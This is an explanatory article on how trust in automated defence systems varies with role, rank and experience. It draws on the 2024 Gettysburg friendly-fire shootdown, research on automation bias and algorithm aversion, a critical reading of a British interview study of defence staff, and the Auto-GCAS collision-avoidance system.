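# How trust in automated systems varies by role, rank and experience in defence and security work

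## What trust in an automated system means and how it is studied in the armed forces

Armed forces and security services use automated systems, which are machines or programs that do part of a task without continuous human control. Examples include autopilots, shipboard computers that sort radar contacts into friends and threats, and AI software that suggests targets to analysts. Research on why people rely on such systems, or refuse to, belongs to human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Much of the early research drew on cockpits, factories and nuclear power plants. Pilots, infantry officers, intelligence analysts and the colonels who approve purchases do not all trust the same system to the same degree, and researchers have tried to find out whether the difference comes from job, rank, branch of service or personal history.

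An accident in the Red Sea shows how much a person's position matters. Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet as it came in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The sailors in the cruiser's combat information center, the room from which the crew directs the fighting, and the two aviators in the jet all relied on the same system, Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which automatically identifies friendly aircraft. The Washington Times (2025) reported from the Navy's investigation that the shift had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot saw the cruiser fire a missile and thought it was aimed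 at a drone or cruise missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group then attacking the ships. The missile from the cruiser then turned toward the jet. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another Super Hornet.

The operators had some chance of catching the fault because other data pointed to friendly aircraft, but the aviators could only eject. The cruiser's captain, who decided to fire, was accountable for the result, and the investigators judged the decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". Misplaced trust in a machine was only part of the cause. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which had spent seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

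### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would have bad consequences. This definition is close to the one that the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), the review that shaped most later work, instead define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to action. *Trust Us* suggests a way to combine the two definitions, in which people weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive and this determines their willingness to depend on the system, so a sergeant can think well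 of a mine-detecting robot and still refuse to walk behind it.

Defence writers also use the word "trust" in other ways. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses it to mean a human's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that the system can do its tasks. This leaves out the consequences of failure. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), written for the people who test US military equipment, defines trust as giving a system power over some of one's goals in the belief that one could not have done better alone. It also reports that the academic literature contains more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and over 60 proposed ways to measure it. Two studies that both report a "trust" score may therefore have measured different things.

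Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves a person's trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it, and it changes with the setting. A drone that navigates well over open desert may deserve much less trust among tall buildings that block its satellite signal. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) reports a British defence analyst's view that a person can distrust a system and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy.

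Reliance is behaviour, namely whether people use a system and whether they follow its output. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to engage it. People may also have to rely on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and in the armed forces an order is enough to make them do so.

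Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is what Lee and See call distrust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter definition, in which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Under this definition, a lieutenant who trusts a sensor because the colonel likes it does not have calibrated trust, even if the sensor works well.

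### A system that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a ship's system labels 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. An operator working without it, from radar tracks and radio calls, gets 70 right. When the operator works with the system, the number they get right depends on how they use it.

| What the operator does | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 90 | 10 |
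| Never follows it and judges alone | 70 | 30 |
| Follows it on 90 aircraft picked at random and judges alone on the other 10 | 88 | 12 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 100 | 0 |

The operator who always follows the system trusts it too much, and all ten of that operator's errors are the system's. The operator who never follows it trusts it too little, because the system had the correct label in at least 20 of that operator's 30 mistakes. Following a 90% system 90% of the time does slightly worse than always following it, because the operator doesn't know which answers to doubt. Only the last row meets the standard that Raees and Papangelis take from earlier work and call appropriate reliance. This means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which nobody manages every time.

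An operator can realistically learn when the system gets worse. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust follows such changes in capability. Suppose 80 of the aircraft arrived while the ship's data feeds worked, and the system labelled 78 of them correctly. The other 20 arrived while the feeds were failing, and it labelled 12 correctly. An operator who follows the system in good conditions and judges alone in bad ones, still at 70% accuracy, gets 78 plus 14, or 92. That is only two more than the system alone, but the operator can achieve it without spotting individual errors, by knowing the state of the equipment, which the new watch on the Gettysburg did not know.

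Counting errors also gives them equal weight, even though some are worse than others. Labelling a friendly jet hostile can get its crew killed, and labelling a missile friendly can get the ship sunk. A commander might reasonably reject the more accurate system if its errors are worse.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is following a system's output when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

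Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if there was evidence contradicting the machine. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. They would also excuse an operator whose workload left no reasonable chance to check. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. The Gettysburg case fits this definition only loosely. There was evidence that the jets were friendly, but the investigators also found skipped procedures and ceasefire calls that the crew ignored or did not hear. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace the bias not only to users but also to technical design and to the organisation that trains people and writes the procedures.

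Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is rejecting a system's output when it is right. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues for the term. That work studied a narrower group, people who turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms human judgement. The broader sense also includes people who reject a system without ever trying it. Industry had this problem well before the armed forces had AI. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

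### Domain, role, rank and experience

Military personnel differ in four ways that affect trust. One is domain, the environment they work in, which may be land, sea, air, or security work such as intelligence and policing. Domain determines how much time a person has and what form a failure takes. For example, a pilot may have only seconds to check a doubtful output, while an analyst may have an afternoon.

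Role is what a person does in relation to the system. Designers know how it works inside and seldom face the consequences in person. Operators use it. Others, like the Super Hornet crew, depend on a system that somebody else operates and have neither its display nor its controls in front of them. Commanders answer for its use, buyers decide whether the force gets it, and regulators decide whether it is safe enough to enter service. Razin and Alexander argue that these groups need different evidence. An operator needs to understand what the system is for and when to expect it to work, but doesn't need most of the inner detail. An engineer who tests it during development needs to see much more of the algorithm. They begin by citing Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2021 that operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems, while commanders must come to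 trust their legal, ethical and moral foundations.

Rank is formal authority. In the US Army, the lowest ranks are enlisted soldiers, from private to sergeant major, who do most of the hands-on work. Next come warrant officers, technical specialists who fly many of the Army's helicopters. Above them are junior officers (lieutenants and captains), who lead small units, then field-grade officers (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels), who run staffs and command larger formations, and then generals. The same title can mean a different rank in another service. A Navy captain, like the one who commanded the Gettysburg, is equal in rank to an Army colonel, three grades above an Army captain.

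Experience covers at least four things: years served, time in combat, hours with the particular system, and technical knowledge. A person may have one kind without the others. A sergeant with three combat tours may never have used the new drone, while a lieutenant straight from an engineering degree may understand its software better than anyone else in the unit. Experience also does not always affect trust in the same way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite one study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, and another in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation.

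The effects of role, rank, experience and age on trust are hard to separate because these factors are closely linked in real forces. Promotion takes years, so senior people are older, have served longer and have moved from operating equipment to supervising those who do. If a 22-year-old corporal and a 48-year-old colonel differ in trust, the difference could come from age, length of service, job or authority. Comparing people of the same age only partly solves this, because a sergeant major and a lieutenant colonel who are both 42 still differ in training and daily work. The same problem arises with the ten people whom Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed, because the less senior among them tended to work on land and those with the most personal control tended to be in the air force.

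Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in several countries in which younger generations trusted AI more than older ones. If this difference reflects the generation people were born into, reluctance among senior officers should fade as today's lieutenants become colonels. If it reflects age, the lieutenants will grow more wary as they are promoted, and commanders will continue to see these systems differently from their troops. A single survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is correct.

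### What each method can and cannot show

Interviews are the best way to learn how people reason about a system. Over a year, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed ten people for an hour each, including two army majors, an engineer with 23 years in the air force and the head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing. They used discourse analysis, which looks for the assumptions in how people talk. Interviewees can raise reasons that no questionnaire would have asked about, but ten people are too few to show how common those reasons are. A research director inside the organisation helped recruit them, which made access easier but may also have affected who took part.

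Attitude surveys put the same questions to many people, so a researcher can compare corporals' answers with colonels'. However, *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that many questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention, and Razin and Alexander add that surveys capture only what people are conscious of. Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found a low average correlation across people, meaning that those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists one study that found a strong link and others in which trust and dependence diverged.

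A survey experiment describes an imaginary system and varies its features at random from one respondent to the next. The conjoint experiment, a common type, varies several features at once. Because respondents receive these versions at random, a difference in their answers shows how a feature affected stated trust. But researchers cannot assign rank at random, so a gap between ranks may reflect other differences between the people who hold them, as in any ordinary survey.

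Behavioural tests measure what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,190 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator, where they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. Automation could take over any of these tasks, and the researchers set it to be 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in one trust questionnaire beforehand and another after every trial.

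Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on. Task and workload mattered more. They handed over tracking and resource management most readily, and they accepted more of the system's prompts when they were busy. They also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, which is hard to reconcile with calibrated trust, though Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a link between stated trust and use, but the result agrees with the review by Patton and Wickens. The participants were also working military aviators, which is unusual, since 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

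Logged behaviour can look the same whether a person follows a system out of confidence or exhaustion. Some researchers therefore add bodily measures, the third type of measure in the guide by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but did not use them to measure trust, reasoning that such signals track stress more closely.

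Records of use, from system logs to accident investigations, come from real operations with lives at stake. A missile fired at the wrong aircraft produces extensive records, while a correct warning that an operator ignored without harm may leave none, so the records probably show automation bias more readily than algorithm aversion. Secrecy removes further detail. For example, the Navy blacked out the names of those responsible for the Gettysburg shootdown and any punishments they received. Researchers also cannot isolate the causes of a real event by repeating it with only one of them changed. On the night of the shootdown, the IFF was faulty, the datalink had been dropping out, the cruiser had cut its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the crew had trained too little with the rest of the group.

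## Three ways defence staff talk about trust: a British interview study

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, both at the University of Southampton, claim on the basis of ten interviews that different groups of defence staff trust machines in different ways. Junior staff who work on land tend to hand over to a system without question, which the researchers call absolute trust. Pilots tend to trust a system only as far as they can control it themselves (self-based trust). People in technical, security and intelligence jobs fall in between and keep revising their opinion of a system as they use it (interactional trust). If the researchers are right, an army should worry about its infantry trusting systems too much, an air force should worry about pilots switching off useful equipment, and the two groups would need different training.

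The interviews were part of two British research projects that ran between 2021 and 2024. One, VESTAS, was about AI systems that engineers can verify as safe and that people trust. The other, HANA-HAIP, was about how people come to trust and accept AI as a partner. According to the University of Southampton, VESTAS aimed to find out how different groups come to see a system as trustworthy and how the setting affects their view. The research combined the sociology of trust with formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. The partner organisation, which the researchers call by the pseudonym DSAS, had expertise in defence and security systems.

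Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard use "trust" in a sociological sense, to mean a process that people keep up through their dealings with a person or machine, rather than an attitude or willingness that a questionnaire could measure at one moment. Most of their interviewees defined it more simply, as reliability or confidence, which leaves out the consequences of a failure.

### How discourse analysis works

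Suppose a pilot tells an interviewer, "I always want to be able to take over." A survey researcher would record this as the pilot's attitude, while a discourse analyst would ask what pilots in general must take for granted for this to be a normal thing for one of them to say. Taylor (2013), in *What is Discourse Analysis?*, defines the method as the close study of language as evidence of social life. Taylor gives the example of old letters, from which we can learn how the writer felt but also, through passing remarks, what people at the time assumed about class or gender. Many analysts therefore avoid reading talk as a direct report of the speaker's thoughts.

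People also use talk to get things done. Goodman (2017), in *How to conduct a psychological discourse analysis*, gives the example of someone who says it is wet outside, hoping to be offered a lift. The imaginary pilot may likewise be both describing a cockpit and defending the standing of pilots.

Goodman writes about discursive psychology, a branch of the method that focuses on what speakers do with their words. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard use another branch, which treats a discourse as a set of shared assumptions that shapes how a group understands the world. For example, someone who assumes that soldiers follow orders may find it natural to accept a machine that a senior officer has approved.

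The analyst first transcribes the interviews. Goodman cites a rule of thumb of ten minutes' work for each minute of talk, or about 100 hours for ten one-hour interviews. The most detailed transcripts mark pauses, emphasis and overlapping speech. The Southampton quotations give little beyond the words, so a reader cannot tell whether an interviewee hesitated before saying they trusted a machine.

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard then coded the interviews, attaching a label to each passage so that they could compare passages with the same label. They first used their research questions as labels. These covered how people define trust, how they trust systems in operations, how much they already trust them, what they know about technical safeguards, whether that knowledge changes their trust, and what makes trustworthy systems hard to achieve.

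After noticing patterns on this first reading, the researchers sketched a typology, a small set of types for sorting what people said, drawing on both the transcripts and the theoretical literature on trust. They then recoded the passages on the first three questions in more depth. For example, a helicopter pilot said that trust starts at "an initial base level" and then goes up or down with each interaction. This passage falls under the definition of trust, and its theme is change through contact. The researchers classed it as interactional trust.

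The researchers analysed the early interviews while they were still conducting the later ones. This is normal in qualitative research and lets interviewers follow up promising ideas. But an interviewer who already has three types in mind may steer a conversation towards them, or hear them where a newcomer would not.

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard describe the three discourses as constructs they chose to pick out, not as facts that any observer would find. Sorting novels into comedies, tragedies and romances is similar. The categories help a reader see what novels have in common, but another critic could group the books differently, and some belong in two categories. To turn the typology into a measurement, the researchers would have needed a fixed rule for assigning passages and a check on whether at least two people applying it separately agreed, but they report no such check.

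Goodman goes further and warns that discourse analysis, like other qualitative methods, is unsuitable for finding differences between groups or establishing causes. The Southampton claim about junior staff, pilots and technical staff involves both. Goodman's rule seems too strict if it means that interviewers must ignore a contrast they notice, since it may be worth testing in a survey. But ten interviews cannot establish a difference between groups. Even if the researchers had chosen their ten people at random, they would have had about an 11% chance of missing a view held by one in five staff.

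Discourse analysts also disagree about whether to use interviews at all. Goodman reports that the psychologist Jonathan Potter considers interview talk contrived and doubts that it carries over to other settings. Susan Speer replies that every setting is partly contrived and that people in interviews are still really talking to someone. Potter's objection has some force for defence staff, because an officer who tells a university researcher that trust matters might talk about it differently in a crew room after the equipment has failed again.

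### Who the ten were

The researchers held semi-structured interviews online, with prepared topics but the freedom to follow up on the answers. They looked for people who varied in domain, role, rank, experience and involvement with automated systems. The interviewees ranged from designers to people with only a vague understanding of the technology. The researchers knew in advance that staff could not discuss some of their work.

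The table gives each person's background and the discourses that Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard illustrate with that person's words.

| Person | Background | Discourses |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 23 years in the Air Force, including front-line work and Chinook helicopters; software and test engineering; regulator | Absolute, interactional |
| P2 | Army major, 12 years' service; combat and special operations, Afghanistan | Absolute, interactional, self-based |
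| P3 | Major in the Army Air Corps; helicopter pilot and instructor | Interactional, self-based |
| P4 | Army reservist, Air Corps; human factors work at a government defence laboratory; Apache helicopters | Absolute, interactional |
| P5 | 13 years at DSAS; doctorate in the design of autonomous submarine vehicles | Absolute |
| P6 | Human factors engineer | Self-based |
| P7 | Principal analyst; research on teams of humans and machines | Absolute |
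| P8 | Principal analyst; technical lead on teams of humans and machines | Interactional; also describes other people's distrust and aircrew's wish for control |
| P9 | Technical lead on force projection; adviser on gun systems | Interactional |
| P10 | Head of innovation, counter-terrorism policing | Self-based |

The interviewees talked about different machines, including drones, underwater vehicles, weapons and satellite navigation in cars. So when two of them differ, the reason may be the equipment they had in mind and have little to do with their rank or service.

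### Absolute, interactional and self-based trust

A person with absolute trust gives up control to somebody or something else without question and stops checking. P5, the designer of underwater vehicles, defined trust as "the ability to be hands off". Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard suggest that absolute trust comes mainly from obedience. Armed forces train people to follow a senior officer's orders without question, and people with this training will accept a machine in the same way if told to use it. They also point to the stakes, since the equipment is expensive and holds secret data. P2, the major with combat experience, argued for trust in the words that gave the paper its title, "Trust equals less death".

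Several of the remarks that the researchers classify as absolute trust fit its definition poorly. P1's trust is conditional, since the system would have to be safe, available, secure and able to perform, and P1 would want it to behave the same way when given the same inputs. An interviewee who works with underwater vehicles said that trust grows when a vehicle repeats what it did before and falls with even slight variations, which is interactional trust by the paper's own definitions. P2's remark about death concerns what trust achieves, and a person could agree with it while checking every output.

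Interactional trust rises and falls with repeated experience of using a system. The researchers compare it to a driver's hand resting on the gearstick, ready to take back control. P4 gave a simple example: "If I tell a drone to turn right, it turns right", and the drone reports back that it has done so. P1 compared the ideal to a good human team, where you do not lose trust in a colleague who fails because the task was beyond them, but adjust how you work together. P2 added that learning a new system takes a long time and that only big training exercises in the field reveal its limits.

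Self-based trust depends on the person's own skill and control. People who talk this way may use a machine heavily, but they regard it as a tool and want to know what they will do when it stops working. P2 said of trust, "It's me knowing… the system works." P10, from counter-terrorism policing, wanted to be able to check a system and understand its constraints, and thought people were often wrong to assume they could take systems at face value. The reasons are partly practical, since a person who can take over has less to fear from a failure, and partly to do with identity. P8 said that aircrew join because "they want to fly the planes", and that if they wanted a machine to do it for them they could earn more in industry.

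It is debatable whether self-based trust is trust in the machine. A pilot who engages an autopilot only because the controls are within reach relies on it for a few seconds at a time and on personal skill for the rest. Yet the same pilot may leave it on for hours, and a soldier who speaks of absolute trust may switch the equipment on only when ordered to. The researchers did not observe anyone using a system, so they cannot say how often what people say about trust differs from how they use the equipment.

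Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard also call the discourses levels one, two and three, but a higher level does not mean more trust. A person can have a lot of interactional trust in a well-tried drone and hardly any in a new one.

### Trust through the chain of command

The idea that military hierarchy creates trust in machines rests mainly on one sentence from P1: "I trust something because I'm told to." Taken literally, this could describe several quite different states of mind.

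A soldier who follows a navigation system's route might only be obeying, while privately expecting the route to be wrong. Or the soldier might trust the system because the army has tested and issued it, as an airline passenger trusts engines that regulators and mechanics have inspected. This kind of trust can match a system's performance quite well, provided the testers did their work and users hear about faults. A third possibility is that years of acting on orders have left the soldier in the habit of not questioning anything official, including machines. This is closest to what Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard have in mind, and it is the most dangerous of the three, because a soldier with that habit would keep following a system after it had started to fail.

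Soldiers in these three states of mind would behave differently. Those who are only obeying would stop using the system once nobody enforced the order. Those who rely on the testers' judgement would stop if they learned that the tests had been poor. Those acting from habit would carry on in both cases. All three kinds of soldier could say what P1 said, so the interviews cannot distinguish them, but an experiment could do so by withdrawing the order for one group and giving another a report that the tests had been poor.

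Hierarchy may also work against trust. Megan Field studied British military culture for a doctorate at the University of Birmingham, which produced *The facilitation of trust in automation* (Field, 2020). Field's 2019 conference paper draws on interviews and focus groups with 20 service members with between seven and 36 years of service. Some said that military training makes people ready to trust in line with command responsibility. Others believed that bad experiences and the loss of personal autonomy in a strict hierarchy hold trust back. They disagreed within branches of the forces as well as between them, which counts against any theory that a person's branch alone determines their view. Only four of the 20 came from the Army, so Field's evidence on land forces is also limited.

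### Checking the pattern against the participants

The Southampton claim is weakest on junior staff on land. The participant list includes no enlisted soldiers, and its only Army members are two majors and a reservist whose rank the researchers do not give. A British major typically commands a company or squadron of roughly a hundred soldiers and gives far more orders than most of them do. None of the ten participants could clearly say from their own current experience whether junior soldiers trust machines absolutely because of how the army trains them.

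P2 did talk about soldiers, and his comments suggest the opposite. He thought most of them understand little of how new systems work inside. He also thought that, because technical failures are hard to predict, soldiers are cautious about relying on a system until they have tested it thoroughly and made it part of their routine. This account is second-hand, but it is the paper's most direct evidence about ordinary soldiers, and it describes something much closer to interactional trust.

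The evidence for the Air Force part of the pattern is similarly weak. The researchers say people in the Air Force lean towards self-based trust, but P1, the only person on the list with Air Force service, supplied the sentence about trusting because of an order, and they never quote him to illustrate self-based trust. P3, the only serving pilot on the list, belongs to the Army Air Corps. He talks about needing to know a system's limits and how it fails, which supports the idea that pilots care about control but not the idea that the Air Force differs from the Army. In their conclusion, the researchers illustrate self-based trust with a lone pilot flying an aeroplane in a war zone, but nobody on the list has that job. The remark about aircrew wanting to fly came from P8, an analyst. Interviews with pilots in the United States are better evidence of what pilots themselves think.

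The researchers place intelligence staff in the middle group, but nobody on the list has a job in intelligence. They use the words of the only security participant, P10 from the police, to illustrate self-based trust. P8 and P9 hold technical posts and do fit the middle group. P5 is just as technical, but his words illustrate absolute trust. The nature of his work may explain this better than his place in a hierarchy. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so the designer of an underwater vehicle often has to release it and wait, and P5 spoke of "the confidence that the kit will come back".

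Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard acknowledge that some participants shifted position, but say that most were consistent. Their quotations suggest otherwise for the four participants with recorded military service, P1, P2, P3 and P4. Each is quoted under at least two discourses, and P2 is quoted under all three. The full transcripts may be more consistent than the extracts, but the published evidence does not show which kind of trust goes with military service.

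One speaker's identity is also in doubt. In the participant list, P7 is a woman who researches teams of humans and machines, but in the text P7 is a man and a software engineer who works with underwater vehicles, which sounds like P5. If P5's words were mislabelled as P7's, the paper quotes nine people rather than ten, and much of its evidence for absolute trust comes from a single engineer. In a sample this small, one such error affects a tenth of the participants.

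The distinction between the three ways of talking still holds, and it is useful. Defence staff do speak of handing over, of learning from use and of keeping control, and they give a reason for each that makes sense in military work. P2's interview is better read as showing that one person can draw on all three, even on a single topic. When discussing what trust means, he spoke of relying on someone to do a task on time, of trust that comes only through hardship or long training, and of knowing for himself that the system works. Discourse analysts would expect this. Goodman notes that speakers usually draw on several ways of arguing, which often contradict one another.

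The pattern by rank and domain is still a guess, though it could be correct. To test it, researchers would need to interview or survey privates, sergeants, junior officers and colonels in each service about the same system, and have coders sort the answers without knowing who gave them.

### Technical knowledge, explanation and sudden failure

The interviews offer more on how technical knowledge affects trust, because several participants design, test or study automated systems for a living. P9 believed that the more people know about how a system works, the more they trust it and themselves. P6, a human factors engineer, argued more narrowly and convincingly that people with a technical background can tell what the system is doing and why, so they know when to step in and when to leave it alone. Such knowledge should raise trust in a good system, but it should also lower trust in a bad one,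 which P9's view leaves out.

The engineer who works with underwater vehicles knows exactly how they are programmed, but he still treats a vehicle in the water like "some kind of sheepdog" and expects it to have some basic intuition. He said he has to keep catching himself. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interpret this as an underlying absolute trust that he knows may be misplaced. His overtrust, despite his technical knowledge, suggests that knowing how a machine works does not always determine how someone feels about it during a task.

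P9 gave three reasons a system can be hard to trust: it is complicated to interact with, it operates in a complicated environment, or its task is complicated. Testers probably overlook the environment most easily, because a system that performs well on a calm range can fail in untested conditions. P9 also recalled adding automation to help users and then not training them enough to use it.

Participants wanted explanations that operators could understand. P10 asked for the system's aims, limits and possible failures to be explained in the users' own language. P1 said that many operators don't understand probabilities, graphs or numerical values, and that his colleagues were working on more meaningful visual displays. A display that reads "hostile, 0.72" doesn't help an operator who can't tell whether 0.72 is high enough to justify firing. A red symbol would be easier to read but would hide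 the uncertainty. The researchers recommend visualisation and closer involvement of users in design, but they did not test any display or explanation, so the interviews cannot show whether these would improve anyone's judgement.

Failure worried people most when it was sudden or unexplained. P3, the helicopter pilot, wanted to know how a system would communicate a failure and whether it would decline gradually. If a sensor gets a little worse as dust builds up, the pilot has time to rely on it less, but if it works perfectly until it stops, the pilot has only the skills they have kept in practice. P3 also said he loses trust when something unexpected happens and he can't work out why, since he then doesn't know whether it will happen again. An explanation can therefore matter even if it comes too late to help with the original problem.

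Some failures may destroy trust permanently. P8 imagined a system that mistakes a school bus for a bus full of enemy fighters, and thought that anyone who had dropped a weapon on the bus would find it very hard to trust the system again. P2 said he would stop trusting a fellow commander who repeatedly failed to turn up at a rendezvous, and would make contingency plans, but if an autonomous vehicle let him down, "it's easier to discard tech as an option". This could lead to algorithm aversion, where an officer discards a useful machine after a failure that he would have planned around in a colleague. But discarding the machine can also be the right decision, especially if no one can explain the failure.

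Participants disagreed about how predictable a system has to be. The underwater engineer's trust depended on a vehicle doing exactly what it did last time. P1 thought that users must give up predicting precisely what a system will do and learn to trust that it will achieve the outcome, with an explanation when it does not. The more freedom a system has to choose its own route or method, the harder it is to satisfy the engineer. P6 would partly have preferred a simple system that works better to a complicated, less effective one.

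P6 also said that when a user is tired and overloaded, "It's just quite nice to go with it". This is the clearest hint of automation bias in the interviews, and it has nothing to do with rank or service. Someone who insists on personal control in the morning may accept whatever the screen suggests at the end of a long shift.

### Absolute trust as an aim

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that trying to build absolute trust is "not only unworkable but unviable", because defence staff are mostly highly trained, work in danger, and want to make their own assessments and use their own skills. They say designers should instead aim for interactional and self-based trust, by building systems that give feedback, explain what they do and let a person step in.

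The conclusion is sound, but the researchers give less weight to the better reason for it, which is that every system fails in some conditions. A person who trusts a system without question will follow it into those conditions, however willing or unwilling the rest of the force is. If the infantry really did trust machines absolutely, as the paper suggests junior land forces do, the argument from failure would apply to them fully, even though the argument from what skilled people want would not.

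The strongest counterargument is time pressure. The researchers start from the point that much defence work leaves no time for a user to stop and ask whether to trust a system. Someone under fire who pauses to check may be killed as a result, and P2's remark about trust and death can be read this way. A rule that people must always be ready to intervene is of little use if they cannot intervene fast enough.

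One answer is for a crew to decide when to trust a system before they use it. They can spend months learning where it works and agree on the conditions in which they will let it run. They don't intervene while those conditions hold, and otherwise they switch it off or check every output. An observer who saw only the system in use would think the crew trusted it completely, although their trust came from experience and had limits. This approach depends heavily on whoever sets the conditions and on the crew's ability to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

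### Later work by the same researchers

No further interviews have appeared, though they would be the obvious next step. The university's page for VESTAS lists two conference papers from 2024, neither co-written by Leonard. Salehi Fathabadi has since returned to the subject in two position papers, arguing for a research programme but reporting no new data on defence staff.

Salehi Fathabadi (2025), in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, argues that engineers who prove systems safe and researchers who study trust rarely work together. In one of the paper's examples, engineers prove that a train control system cannot cause a collision on a given track, but operators override it because they don't understand its decisions. Salehi Fathabadi proposes including trustworthiness in the mathematics. An action would count as trustworthy if it is explainable to a user with a given level of expertise, predictable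 for the task and safe within the limits of the setting. The same action could then be trustworthy for an engineer but not for a private, because only the engineer can follow the explanation. This definition confuses how much a system deserves trust with how well somebody understands it. It also requires predictability, whereas P1 had argued that users should stop expecting to predict exactly what a system will do.

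Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, comes closer to the idea of interactional trust. It proposes that engineers should verify whether trust changes appropriately as evidence comes in, rather than whether it stays above some threshold. In simplified form the proposed rule is

G(E → F A)

where E means that a user takes in evidence about the system, and A means that the user's trust adapts to this evidence according to agreed criteria. G stands for "at all times" and F for "eventually". The rule therefore requires that whenever users receive evidence about a system, their trust must sooner or later adjust to it. A soldier who goes on trusting a failing machine because of an order would break the rule.

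The word "eventually" is a problem for military use because it sets no deadline. An operator who learns at noon that a sensor is faulty and stops trusting it at midnight satisfies the formula, even if the ship fired at one o'clock because of the sensor's reading. A version for defence would need a time limit, which would have to be much shorter for a pilot than for an analyst. Salehi Fathabadi illustrates the rule with self-driving cars at a road junction and presents it as a sketch that nobody has yet built or tested.

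## Aircrew, ground troops and submariners

The ten British interviews could not show whether people in the air force and the army trust machines differently. In studies of particular machines, other researchers have questioned or observed several hundred pilots and soldiers, most of them American. They have learned a good deal about fighter pilots, less about ground troops and almost nothing about submariners.

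### A system that takes the controls

When a fighter is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control from the pilot, flies the aircraft clear and then hands control back. If pilots trust a machine only as far as they can control it, they should object to this system. The US Air Force introduced it into the fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

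It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when the pilot loses track of which way is up or passes out during a hard turn. Earlier systems only gave a warning. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, give three reasons why warnings weren't enough. False alarms led pilots to turn them off, a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented can't respond, and a pilot who does respond may fly the wrong manoeuvre.

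Auto-GCAS uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate the jet on a digital map of the terrain. It then predicts the jet's path and compares it with the shape of the ground nearby. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the danger has passed.

The hard part was deciding when the system should pull up. Pulling up early would be safe but would disrupt low flying and attack runs. Engineers therefore had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier designers had set the limit by height above the ground, but these engineers set it by time. They found that pilots would accept a recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment at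 which a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

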